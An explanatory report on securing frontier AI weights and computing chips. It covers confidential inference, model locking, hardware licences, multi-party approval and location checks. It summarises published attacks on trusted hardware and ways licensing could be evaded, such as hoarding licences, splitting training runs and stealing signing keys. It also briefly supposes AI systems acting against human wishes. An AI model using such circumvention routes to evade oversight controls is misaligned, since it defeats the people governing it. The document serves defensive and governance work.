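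In November, Anthropic published a set of papers on lattices, the mathematical objects behind NIST's new post-quantum standards for delivering keys and signing messages. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a quantum computer could in theory solve certain problems on structured lattices much faster than cryptographers had believed. But even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only for lattices with a structure far larger than the standards use, and advises people who rely on the standards to do nothing for now.

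Homomorphic encryption may deserve a closer look because its most efficient schemes also rely on structured lattices, usually much larger than those in the standards, and the new method's advantage grows with the size of the structure. The group did not assess those schemes. It did mention separate attacks on structured lattices that are slightly faster than earlier ones and need no quantum computer. These attacks follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem always takes exponential time. Many hardness arguments had assumed that hypothesis.

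On 2 December American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, but they have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They also said that the post-quantum standards are not affected and that the discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers, which *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) had presented as the background to the government's warning.

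The proposed remedy suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key schemes. The companies and the government want everyone to move quickly to the post-quantum standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Those standards replace public-key encryption and signatures but not AES, so adopting them would not fix a broken AES. The National Security Agency likewise told operators of sensitive systems to inventory their public-key algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agency's guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken and accepts 3,072-bit keys for RSA, an established public-key system, as a stopgap. The conclusion that public-key schemes are affected is still an inference from official advice, and the companies' silence about AES does not show whether it is secure.

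As of 5 December 2026, nothing published weakens full AES, the cipher most likely to protect the weights. Key delivery is weaker. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to read later. If one of them has recorded a key sent to a data centre under a vulnerable scheme, and also has a copy of the encrypted weights, neither a new scheme nor a new key will protect that copy. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker trying to recover a key in transit would have to break both. It also wants each scheme to be easy to replace. A developer with only a few sites could avoid public-key delivery and send the key by courier, as the Air Force used to do with its missile codes.

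### People, hardware and policy

Every proof about a cipher assumes that the key is random and secret and that the program does what its designer intended. Programmers often break the second assumption. Before working on the mathematics, Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, which Anthropic attributes to errors in the code, not the algorithms. A faulty random-number generator can be as harmful, because a 256-bit key drawn from a million possibilities is no harder to guess than a six-digit code.

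The proofs also usually treat the computer as a sealed box whose inner workings an attacker cannot observe. But an attacker can measure how much time and electricity a real chip uses, and both can depend on the secrets inside. Trusted hardware is designed to be closer to a sealed box while running at a tolerable speed. No theorem can establish how strong it is, because that depends on engineering and has to be tested.

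The people who hold the shares may approve a request because a colleague said it was urgent, much as an official once accepted an aide's word that President Clinton still had his code card. Secret sharing proves that at least three holders took part, but not that they understood the request or were free from threats.

Somebody also has to decide who holds shares of the key, which requests they should refuse, and whether a court or a government may order them to comply. A developer, its cloud provider and its government could each hold a share. The same method could require either any two of them or all three to agree before the model can be opened.

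## Designs for weights that open only inside approved chips

Computing on encrypted weights is still thousands of times too slow for a frontier model, so companies are building systems that decrypt the weights before using them. These systems lock the weights by decrypting them only inside a sealed processor running a program that the developer has approved. The fullest public description is *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. It assumes three parties that want to avoid having to trust one another: the model's owner, the customer who sends it questions, and the service provider that owns the machines.

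The owner wants to hide the weights from the other two parties, and the customer wants to hide the questions and answers. These goals need separate designs, and a system can achieve either without the other. A product sold as "confidential inference" (inference means running a trained model) may therefore not lock the model.

### From encrypted file to running model

Engineers first encrypt the weights and sign the result on the developer's own computers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes wrapping the encrypted model in a container image, the standard package for cloud software, so that it cannot be used until it reaches a verified machine. At this stage the developer does not have to trust anyone else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup of the weights would defeat all the later protections, and their design does not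 cover backups or training.

The service provider then starts a sealed environment, and the machine has to prove what it is. On current servers, this takes two signed reports, one from the main processor and one from the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. Each chip signs with a key that its maker put in at the factory. The owner has to trust the makers to have kept those keys secret and built chips that measure their software correctly.

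A key service compares the reports with the owner's policy. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks:

1. The signature must trace back to the maker's certificate.
2. The measurement, a digital fingerprint of the software, must match an approved one.
3. The report must include a random number that the service has only just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

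Whoever can change the policy effectively holds the key. If the owner rents the key service from the company that hosts the model, that company's administrators might be able to approve a different program. A key service under the host's control would have the same weakness as the Minuteman launch centres before 1977. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest restricting the provider's access to its own administrative controls, as Amazon aims to do with its Nitro servers. They add that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify, although a third party has examined Amazon's.

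If the checks pass, the service sends the key in a form that only the sealed environment can read. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs in most of these systems, says the host's operating system never has access to the unencrypted model. The weights can reach the GPU in two ways. In the first, the main processor passes along encrypted weights that only the GPU can decrypt. In the second, the main processor decrypts the weights inside its own sealed environment and encrypts them again for the GPU. NVIDIA's current servers use the second method, so a flaw in either chip's protection could expose the weights.

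While the model runs, the program inside the sealed environment can read the weights. RAND's recommendations for its fourth security level would limit that program to decrypting the weights, running the model and sending out the answer, and would forbid it to output the weights, the key or any intermediate values. Attestation proves which program is running but cannot prove that the program obeys these limits, so an approved program that leaks would still pass all three checks. The owner therefore also depends on the people who wrote and audited the program.

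The owner ends access by telling the service to stop releasing the key. This takes effect when the machine next restarts, because the decrypted weights exist only in memory. Stopping a model that is already running is harder, because the approved program has to erase the key and the weights when its permission expires, and it needs a clock that the host cannot turn back. Shorter permissions give the owner tighter control, but a brief failure of the key service would then shut down legitimate users too.

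### What companies have built

Sealed environments existed on main processors for years before anyone could use them for large AI models. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support them, shipping with the feature in July 2023. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that NVIDIA began the research around 2019 because one customer asked for it. NVIDIA later extended protection to whole servers of eight Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, by giving all eight to a single customer. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the traffic between GPUs. The Rubin generation extends protection to an entire rack of 72 GPUs, and in *Confidential AI Solutions* NVIDIA offers frontier developers a version called Confidential Bare Metal for models spread across many companies' data centres.

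NVIDIA has also published a reference design for running proprietary models on customer-owned machines. This is the closest commercial parallel to American bombs on allied airfields, because the developer owns a model that runs on somebody else's hardware.

Microsoft's service on its Azure cloud runs a language model in a sealed virtual machine. Bicakci reports that the service publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions, so customers can check what will process their data. That is strong evidence of a working attestation system, but it mainly benefits the customer. Anthropic's paper deals with the weights directly, but it sets out design principles rather than describing a running service. Gekker and colleagues say that Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing into production,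 and that the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial.

Part of that gap comes from the variety of chips. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's. As of early 2026, elsiejang1 found no public sign that Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips had comparable protection of their own, and a Google representative confirmed this for the TPUs. AMD's GPUs relied on an encrypted connection to a sealed main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept such a connection as a fallback but concede that it is not fully secure. If a developer puts the same weights on several kinds of chip, a thief can target the least protected kind, so the lock works only if the developer keeps those weights off unprotected hardware.

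### How much speed the lock costs

Developers will not use a lock that makes a model much slower, because they would have to buy more chips to serve the same customers. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* puts performance at 98 per cent of normal. Two teams outside the company tested its Blackwell chips in 2026 and found that they can reach this figure, but not with standard software. Both teams work for businesses that promote confidential computing, so they have some reason to want the slowdown to be small, though each also published unfavourable results.

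Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used one server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each model with protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, compared the newer B300 with an H200 from the previous generation.

| Hardware | Model and its number of weights | Software | Output lost | Source |
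|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Default | 11% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Default | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| One B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | One setting changed | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion | Default | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Modified | About 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Modified | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
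| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | Modified | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | Modified, some features off | 11% with short inputs, 2% with long | Asad and Grunseid |

The arithmetic inside the GPU is hardly affected. Yin and Wang measured large multiplications on the B300 at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. The delay comes from moving instructions and data between the sealed processor and the GPU, because each crossing needs encryption and some preparation. Asad and Grunseid found that every instruction sent to a single GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. For a GPU working alone, the proportional increase in the time per step is roughly

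(n × 12 microseconds) / t

where n is the number of instructions per step and t is the unprotected time. (In each step, the model produces one token for every request it is handling.) In one test, a small model took 4.51 milliseconds per step and needed about 185 instructions, so the formula predicts an increase of about 2.2 milliseconds, or 49 per cent. The measured time was 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 51 per cent. If a larger model took 45 milliseconds per step with the same number of instructions, the increase would be only about 5 per cent. Programmers can reduce it further by bundling many instructions into one.

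This explains why model size alone does not predict the slowdown. A big model does more arithmetic per instruction, which hides the delay, but it also needs several GPUs, and the encrypted links between them carry about 10 to 18 per cent less data. The slowdown from these links depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend exchanging data, and better software cannot remove it. The overall slowdown is smaller for longer answers. With the 229-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, it fell from about 14 per cent for answers of 256 tokens to about 1 per cent for 2,048.

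Faster chips can make the proportional loss worse, because everything speeds up except the crossings. In the table, the same model with default software loses about twice as much on the B300 as on the H200. Protection also slows model loading. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-weight model onto a protected GPU with the standard software, and 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loading program. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs made during limited access to the machine, so the large effects are more reliable than differences of a few points.

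Earlier tests are consistent with this. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reported less than 1 per cent added delay for a 32-billion-weight model with long inputs, in a prototype built only to measure delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly similar loss of output for two model sizes, but with protection on, the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

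Speed is no longer a good reason to refuse the lock for a model that fits on a single server. The largest model in these tests had 397 billion weights and fitted on one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. A model with several trillion may need more than one server, a setup Asad and Grunseid did not test. They warn that the protected mode blocks the usual direct route between GPUs in different servers, so the data has to detour through the main processors. NVIDIA's rack-sized systems should avoid some of this by putting more GPUs within one protected unit.

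### What the chip makers leave out

Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection works and measured its overhead. Neither such a benchmark nor a working prototype can show whether a capable intruder could extract the weights.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design these products to resist hostile software, including a compromised host operating system, but their security guarantees exclude attacks by someone who can physically tamper with the server. RAND's fourth security level calls for protection against physical attack, but RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs lacked it.

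Accounts differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. Yin and Wang say that the GPU leaves its memory unencrypted and uses access controls to keep other parties out, and elsiejang1 says the same of the H100. The second account is more convincing because Yin and Wang draw on a detailed study of the chips' architecture. Access controls are enough to stop another program on the machine, but they would not stop a laboratory that could read the memory directly. The H100 also leaves some information about its workload visible, and the timing of its data transfers might reveal more.

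Servers with several GPUs have a further weakness. On the B300, software that the host controls sets up the connections between GPUs, and Yin and Wang found that a customer cannot yet verify that software or the routes it chooses. The links are encrypted, so this does not give the host access to the weights, but their owner must still trust the host for a part of the machine that attestation was supposed to cover.

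### Published attacks and the makers' replies

Researchers have repeatedly defeated sealed environments, and the makers' responses depend mainly on whether the attack needed physical access. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack used software running on the same machine to extract protected data and signing keys from Intel's SGX environments. Intel fixed the processors' internal code and let remote parties check whether a machine had the fix. In 2023, CacheWarp let an attacker who controlled the host's software defeat AMD's sealed virtual machines, and AMD issued an update for its third-generation server processors.

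Three attacks published in October 2025 required physical access. Battering RAM bypassed the protections of Intel and AMD servers after brief access to the machine. WireTap recovered the key an Intel SGX server uses to sign its attestations. TEE.fail extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD servers and undermined the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs attached to them. The equipment for each attack cost about $1,000 or less. Intel and AMD answered that physical attacks were outside the scope of their products, and AMD said it planned no fix.

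A company that rents machines from a well-guarded cloud provider can reasonably rely on the lock to protect the weights from remote hackers and most of the provider's staff, and on the guards to prevent physical attacks. This works poorly for weights in a country whose government might want them, because that government could replace the guards and keep a server for as long as it liked. In Wiesner's terms, today's sealed processors help against a disturbed individual and perhaps an ally with brief access, but not against a state that seizes the hardware.

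The theft of a signing key is more serious than the loss of one server, because the thief could sign a false report and the key service might then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The owner can limit the damage by accepting reports only from particular chips in particular buildings and by refusing any chip whose key may have leaked. Both measures depend on the owner learning of the theft in time, and a state that had stolen a signing key would try to hide it.

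### Hardware that could resist a state

Gekker and colleagues write that existing sealed environments "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". Even the best installations rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. They propose a "secure weight module", a device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system and could not run general programs. It would do little besides take users' questions and return answers.

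The module would hold the weights in one part of its memory, which the device could write to only once, and the questions, working values and answers in another. Fixed circuits would let the weights enter the calculation but never pass into the second part, which users can reach. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the case would erase the module's secrets if it detected an intrusion. A simple, single-purpose chip would be easier to check mathematically than a GPU with billions of transistors.

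Nobody has built a module that decrypts model weights only inside approved chips. The proposal aims for a performance loss below 10 per cent. Leading firms estimate that resistance to state-level tampering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. The longer estimate would miss a non-profit task force's 2028 or 2029 target for the highest security level. The existing American standard for tamper-resistant devices offers limited help because its drafters did not explicitly design it to resist states. Even if the module worked perfectly, a customer could, over time, train an imitation of the model on its answers.

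In the extreme case, a manufacturer would build the weights permanently into the chip's circuits. The customer's machine would then hold no weights file or decryption key to steal, so a thief would have to take the chip apart and reconstruct the weights from its physical structure. But the chip would work for anyone who had it unless the maker added a separate lock. The developer also could not correct or update the model, and someone would have to guard the factory's design files because they would be another copy of the weights.

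### Locking a model while it is being trained

In every design so far, the developer has an unencrypted copy of the model before the lock goes on. With model locking, the developer would have no such copy, because the chips would encrypt the weights as training produced them and an oversight body would hold the key. A developer could spend a large sum training a model and still be unable to run it until the body agreed. This is the AI design most like the arrangement Harold Agnew had in mind for NATO.

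*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes model locking in a proposed "Compute Pause Button", an international system for halting dangerous training. Most of the system's mechanisms come from a 2024 report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a private version of the same idea. They suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights sealed from the start of training, so that even the owner's staff cannot read them directly.

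Al Ramiah and colleagues say that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that change the hardware, are not ready for use, and they do not assume that governments are willing or that suitable institutions exist. They also argue that technical controls would fail without a system for tracking chips and laws to back it up. A developer with enough untracked chips could train an unlocked model. The computing threshold for the controls would also need regular revision, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

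The engineering evidence is also weaker for training than for running a finished model. Hopper GPUs cannot protect large-scale training. On eight Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that protected training took 11 to 13 per cent longer with a common number format and 24 per cent longer with a more compact format that developers use to save time. Frontier developers train on many thousands of GPUs across many servers, where the blocked direct route between machines would matter much more. These results make model locking plausible on one server, but they give little evidence of how much it would slow training at the scale where an oversight body would want it.

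Before releasing a model, developers also need to test it for dangerous abilities, correct its faults and sometimes examine its weights to learn how it behaves. If the oversight body gave them the key for this work, they could make an unlocked copy and would never need permission again. The body would have to keep the key and approve each kind of work separately, with the tests and corrections running inside the sealed chips.

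## Designs for chips that need a licence or several approvals

An oversight body that cannot lock a model's weights could still control the chips that run them. A developer or a thief would have the unencrypted file but would need permission to use a powerful computer. This lock would work on any model, including open-weight models that are already public. Its main weakness is that the same file runs equally well on a chip without the lock.

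### Offline licensing

In the simplest proposal, a chip does a fixed amount of work and then stops until its owner supplies a new licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add by updating the firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and the amount of work allowed. A regulator signs it with a private key, and the firmware contains the public key for checking the signature.

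1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of the chips.
2. If the regulator approves, it returns a signed licence for each chip.
3. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before.
4. The chip records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot alter, and adds the allowance to a counter.
5. The counter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another valid licence.

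The owner can carry the licence to the chip on a memory stick, so the system works in a data centre with no outside connection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip. Because the owner could easily block a command to stop, the system relies on the licence expiring, and a regulator ends the owner's access by declining to renew the licence.

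Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days of continuous work it performs

10¹⁵ × 60 × 60 × 24 × 30 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹

operations. If a thief takes the chip just after its owner has loaded a licence of that size, the thief gets at most a month of full use. Running the chip a tenth of the time would stretch the licence to ten months, because the counter measures work and not dates. Petrie would count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, which are a closer measure of time. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about eight days on an NVIDIA A100 running at 1.41 billion cycles a second. In his design, switching the chip off also forfeits whatever remains of the licence.

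Shorter licences would leave a thief with less licensed time but would use up the chip's permanent memory faster. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licences. If each licence used one bit, 60 bits would last five years with monthly licences but little more than a year with weekly ones.

Owners could also hoard licences. An owner who had saved six monthly licences could keep using a chip for half a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. The regulator could demand signed proof that a chip had used its previous licence before issuing the next. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number for the regulator to sign, so that nobody could prepare a licence in advance.

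*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a stronger design for future chips, which uses random numbers. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each check for current authorisation and halt an essential function without it, so defeating a single block would not free the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger, because the estimate leaves out the space needed for protection against physical attack.

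Intel already sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. This shows that a manufacturer can run such a system, but Intel's customers have much less reason to attack it than a smuggler or a government cut off from AI chips would.

### The keys that renew the licences

Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could issue valid licences for every chip in the system. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, which works on the same principle as splitting a key among several holders. But this would not protect the manufacturer's key for signing firmware. A thief with that key could sign firmware that omitted the licence check, and the chips would accept it as genuine.

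Recovering from a leak would also be difficult. If the regulator's public key is in the firmware, the manufacturer can issue an update that replaces it, but people using forged licences would have no reason to install the update. In the design with thousands of security blocks, the public keys are part of the circuitry, so nobody could replace them after manufacture.

If the regulator could not or would not renew licences, every licensed chip would stop within one licence period, including chips that run hospitals' software or a government's own systems. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers, or AI systems acting against human wishes, might exploit a remote shut-off to disable computing infrastructure. General Lemnitzer raised a similar objection to nuclear locks in 1962. Longer licences give the regulator more time to recover from a failure, but they also give a thief more time before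 the chips stop working.

### Several approvals for one training run

Sastry and colleagues also consider dividing the power to start a large training run among several parties, which might include government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. The chips would begin only after every party had signed the particular job that the developer wanted to run. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places multi-party control in the third phase of a proposed agreement among chip-producing states, because features built into chips take time to develop.

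Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent and describe them as systems that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. The basic mechanism is the same, since in both cases the people with the machine cannot use it until somebody else supplies a secret or a signature. But a PAL opens for anyone who enters the correct code. The requirement for several people comes from the two-person rule and from the way the military divides and distributes the codes.

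One government controlled the American PAL codes, and its officers worked in one chain of command, but the parties holding the keys to a training run might be rivals, each with a veto. A better nuclear comparison is the "blocking button" that President Kravchuk wanted for the missiles in Ukraine but could not have without Russia's agreement. Governments with advanced chips would likewise have to agree to a system that let others stop their work.

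Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes could block desirable progress and give each holder great power. Requiring only a majority of signatures would prevent any one party from blocking a run, but the majority could then approve a run that one government considered a threat to its survival. No one has settled who would choose the parties or what would happen if one of them failed to answer.

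An officer who enters a PAL code knows what the weapon does, but the parties to a training run would sign a program, a set of data and an amount of computing before anyone could be sure what the finished model could do. Developers also adjust long runs and replace failed chips as they go, so they would have to collect new signatures for each change or get approval for a description loose enough to allow it.

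The parties asked to approve a training run would need enough information to judge it, and some of that information would be commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. These proofs currently take too much computing to cover a whole frontier training run, according to work that Ansari reviews.

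If only large runs need approval, a developer can try to avoid it by splitting a run into smaller jobs. The open-weight model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that its developers could in theory have presented the work as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. To prevent this, the chips, or the companies operating them, would have to detect that the jobs belonged together.

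A chip can measure the operations it performs, the data it moves and the other chips it communicates with. These measurements reveal a fair amount about the type of work. In one study that Ansari reviews, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody had systematically tested it against users trying to disguise their work. But the measurements do not reveal the work's purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching a computer system for vulnerabilities. The computation is the same whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

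Multi-party approval could reliably stop a training run that the parties had not signed, if the hardware was secure. The parties could still unknowingly approve a run that produced a dangerous model, and the approval system would not stop people from misusing the model afterwards.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious design, which Petrie and colleagues call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let governments change the rules after the chips are in use. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a smaller "guarantee processor", and all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through it. The guarantee processor could produce signed records of the AI chip's work, or block any work that broke a rule.

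Suppose three chips contribute to training a model. Their guarantee processors sign receipts for X, Y and Z operations, and another processor combines these into a receipt for the total. A regulator could receive only a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without details of how the developer trained the model. The receipts must record the source of each contribution so that the system does not count any work twice.

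The same equipment could enforce a licence, require several governments to approve a run, or stop a model from leaving a group of approved chips. The guarantee processor might also require new firmware every three months and shut the AI chip down if the owner did not install it. Whoever signs the firmware could then change the rules. That might be the owner alone, one government or a large majority of states. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it, and want those states to monitor the factories too.

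These designs depend on the case around the chip, since the chip's owner may be the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy specialists, describes several kinds of case that respond to tampering. One has a fine mesh that senses an intrusion. Another fills its interior with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect. On detecting an attack, the case could erase the chip's keys, blow tiny fuses or physically destroy the chip, much as some nuclear weapons disable themselves.

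A case that relies on sensors might be defenceless while the chip is in transit, because sensors need power. A possible solution is to derive the chip's key from tiny manufacturing variations in the case, so that damage to the case would change the key and the chip could no longer decrypt its secrets. Heat is a harder problem. Engineers developed much of the existing protection for smart cards and other low-power devices, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the case has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. A sealed case also makes repairs difficult.

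False alarms that are negligible for one chip become a problem in a large data centre. Suppose each case gives a false alarm once in a hundred years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 false alarms a year. If the case only erases keys, technicians might restore the chip after an inspection. If it destroys the chip, the owner loses one per cent of the cluster every year. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but this would not prevent false alarms.

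FlexHEG's proposers are confident that some version of it is feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop. A state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the system by producing chips without the guarantee processor.

### Location checks and limits on connections

A narrower proposal, which underlies the US Chip Security Act, is to check that a chip is still in the country its buyer declared. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long a signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area.

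The location estimate is rough because internet routes are indirect and sometimes congested. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes treating advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium, puts the accuracy at tens to hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, but may not be near a border. An owner who delays the replies only makes the chip look farther away, and the regulator could treat a suspicious delay as a failed check. The more serious risk is that someone extracts the chip's private key, because a different device could then answer in its place.

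Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that several dozen servers could run location checks on chips for less than $1 million over several years. This is one of the cheapest proposals, and it could help to catch smugglers. But location checks reveal little about who is using a model, since a customer in another country can rent a chip without moving it.

Regulators could also limit how many chips work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe a fixed group of chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. In a more flexible version, each chip would have a cap on its connections that only an authorised body could raise. Both designs would hinder large training runs but not small jobs. However, developers have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and one such project needed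 to synchronise its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models were well below the frontier, but limits on connections will achieve less as such methods improve.

### Slowing AI work selectively

Most of these designs either let a chip run or stop it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes slowing AI work while other programs continue almost normally. The slowdown is meant for cases where an AI system may be acting against its users but nobody is certain enough of the danger to shut down the whole chip.

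One design uses four controls that restrict the chip's memory. In a simulation of an A100 running a language model, cutting the L2 cache, a store of frequently used data, to an eighth of its size made the chip 80 per cent slower at reading a prompt but only 3 per cent slower at writing the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly cut reading speed by 3 per cent and writing speed by 80 per cent. An operator would therefore need more than one control to slow both reading and writing. Six ordinary programs lost much less speed than the AI tasks, except for one program under one of the controls. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond, to have its full effect.

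These results show that AI work depends on memory in a way that hardware can exploit, but the simulation assumed that nobody could alter the chip, so it did not test whether the controls would resist an attacker. Ma and colleagues also leave it to others to detect the danger and send an authenticated command. The controls only distinguish AI from other computing, so they would slow a medical assistant as much as a model designing a pathogen. If users can divide the work among machines, five chips slowed to a fifth of their normal speed would do as much as one unrestricted chip.

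### Ratings of how ready the designs are

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The deployable ones are mostly administrative, such as export controls, inspections and cloud companies' usage records. O'Gara and colleagues, whose workshop met in August 2024, listed open problems for several of the same ideas without using a rating scale.

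| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Problems raised by the 2024 workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Accuracy near borders, false alarms, use with millions of chips |
| Location checks with strong tamper resistance | Requires research | Keeping private keys from the chip's owner |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research | Users can reset today's counters |
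| Licences enforced by hardware, and off-switches | Requires research | Handling licences for hundreds of thousands of chips; tampering with counters |
| FlexHEG records and rules | Requires research | Heat, repairs and false alarms in sealed cases |
| Connection limits built into chips | Speculative | Where to enforce the limit; training across separate sites |
| Several parties approving a training run | Speculative | How several parties would issue licences |

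Ansari also gives remote shut-off two ratings. The engineering requires research, while the politics are speculative because few countries would want a foreign government to be able to disable their computers. Sastry and colleagues had earlier reached a similar judgement, calling hardware enforcement in general "highly speculative".

Petrie was more optimistic about licences. In 2024 he estimated that a firmware prototype would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that deployment within a year was possible. The two views are compatible, because Petrie's quick version used security features that the H100 already appeared to have and would have been open to physical attack, whereas Ansari was asking when licences could withstand a determined owner.

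All these ratings are Ansari's own expert judgements, based on published work rather than tests. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious view. Some of the published work was already old. For instance, the review states that sealed GPUs cannot yet work together, although NVIDIA had by then extended its protection to servers with eight of them. Secret work by chip makers or governments may also be further ahead. But Ansari found that nobody had manufactured either flexHEG or the chip with thousands of security blocks, or tested them against physical attacks. Until someone builds and tests them, a rating of "requires research" is an informed guess that the research will succeed.

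### Chips already in use

Even a perfect design for licensed chips would not cover chips made earlier. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing more unlocked chips every year, and favour methods that can work on existing hardware. A firmware update might reach many of those chips. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or as a condition of future purchases, and that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Large companies would probably comply, but the smugglers the update is meant to stop would not.

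Replacing the chips takes longer. Ansari adopts an estimate that the hardware would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore have a broad effect between late 2031 and 2034. Governments could impose such a feature because a few companies in a few countries now make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects this advantage to last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones, so governments could lose the chance if work starts slowly.

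Companies typically replace AI chips after about three years, but the old chips still work after they are sold. They would be inefficient for training a frontier model but might be good enough for someone who only wanted to run a stolen one. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that officials verify the disposal of obsolete chips, as they do for nuclear and chemical materials, but this would help only with chips officials had tracked.

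### The case for raising cost and delay

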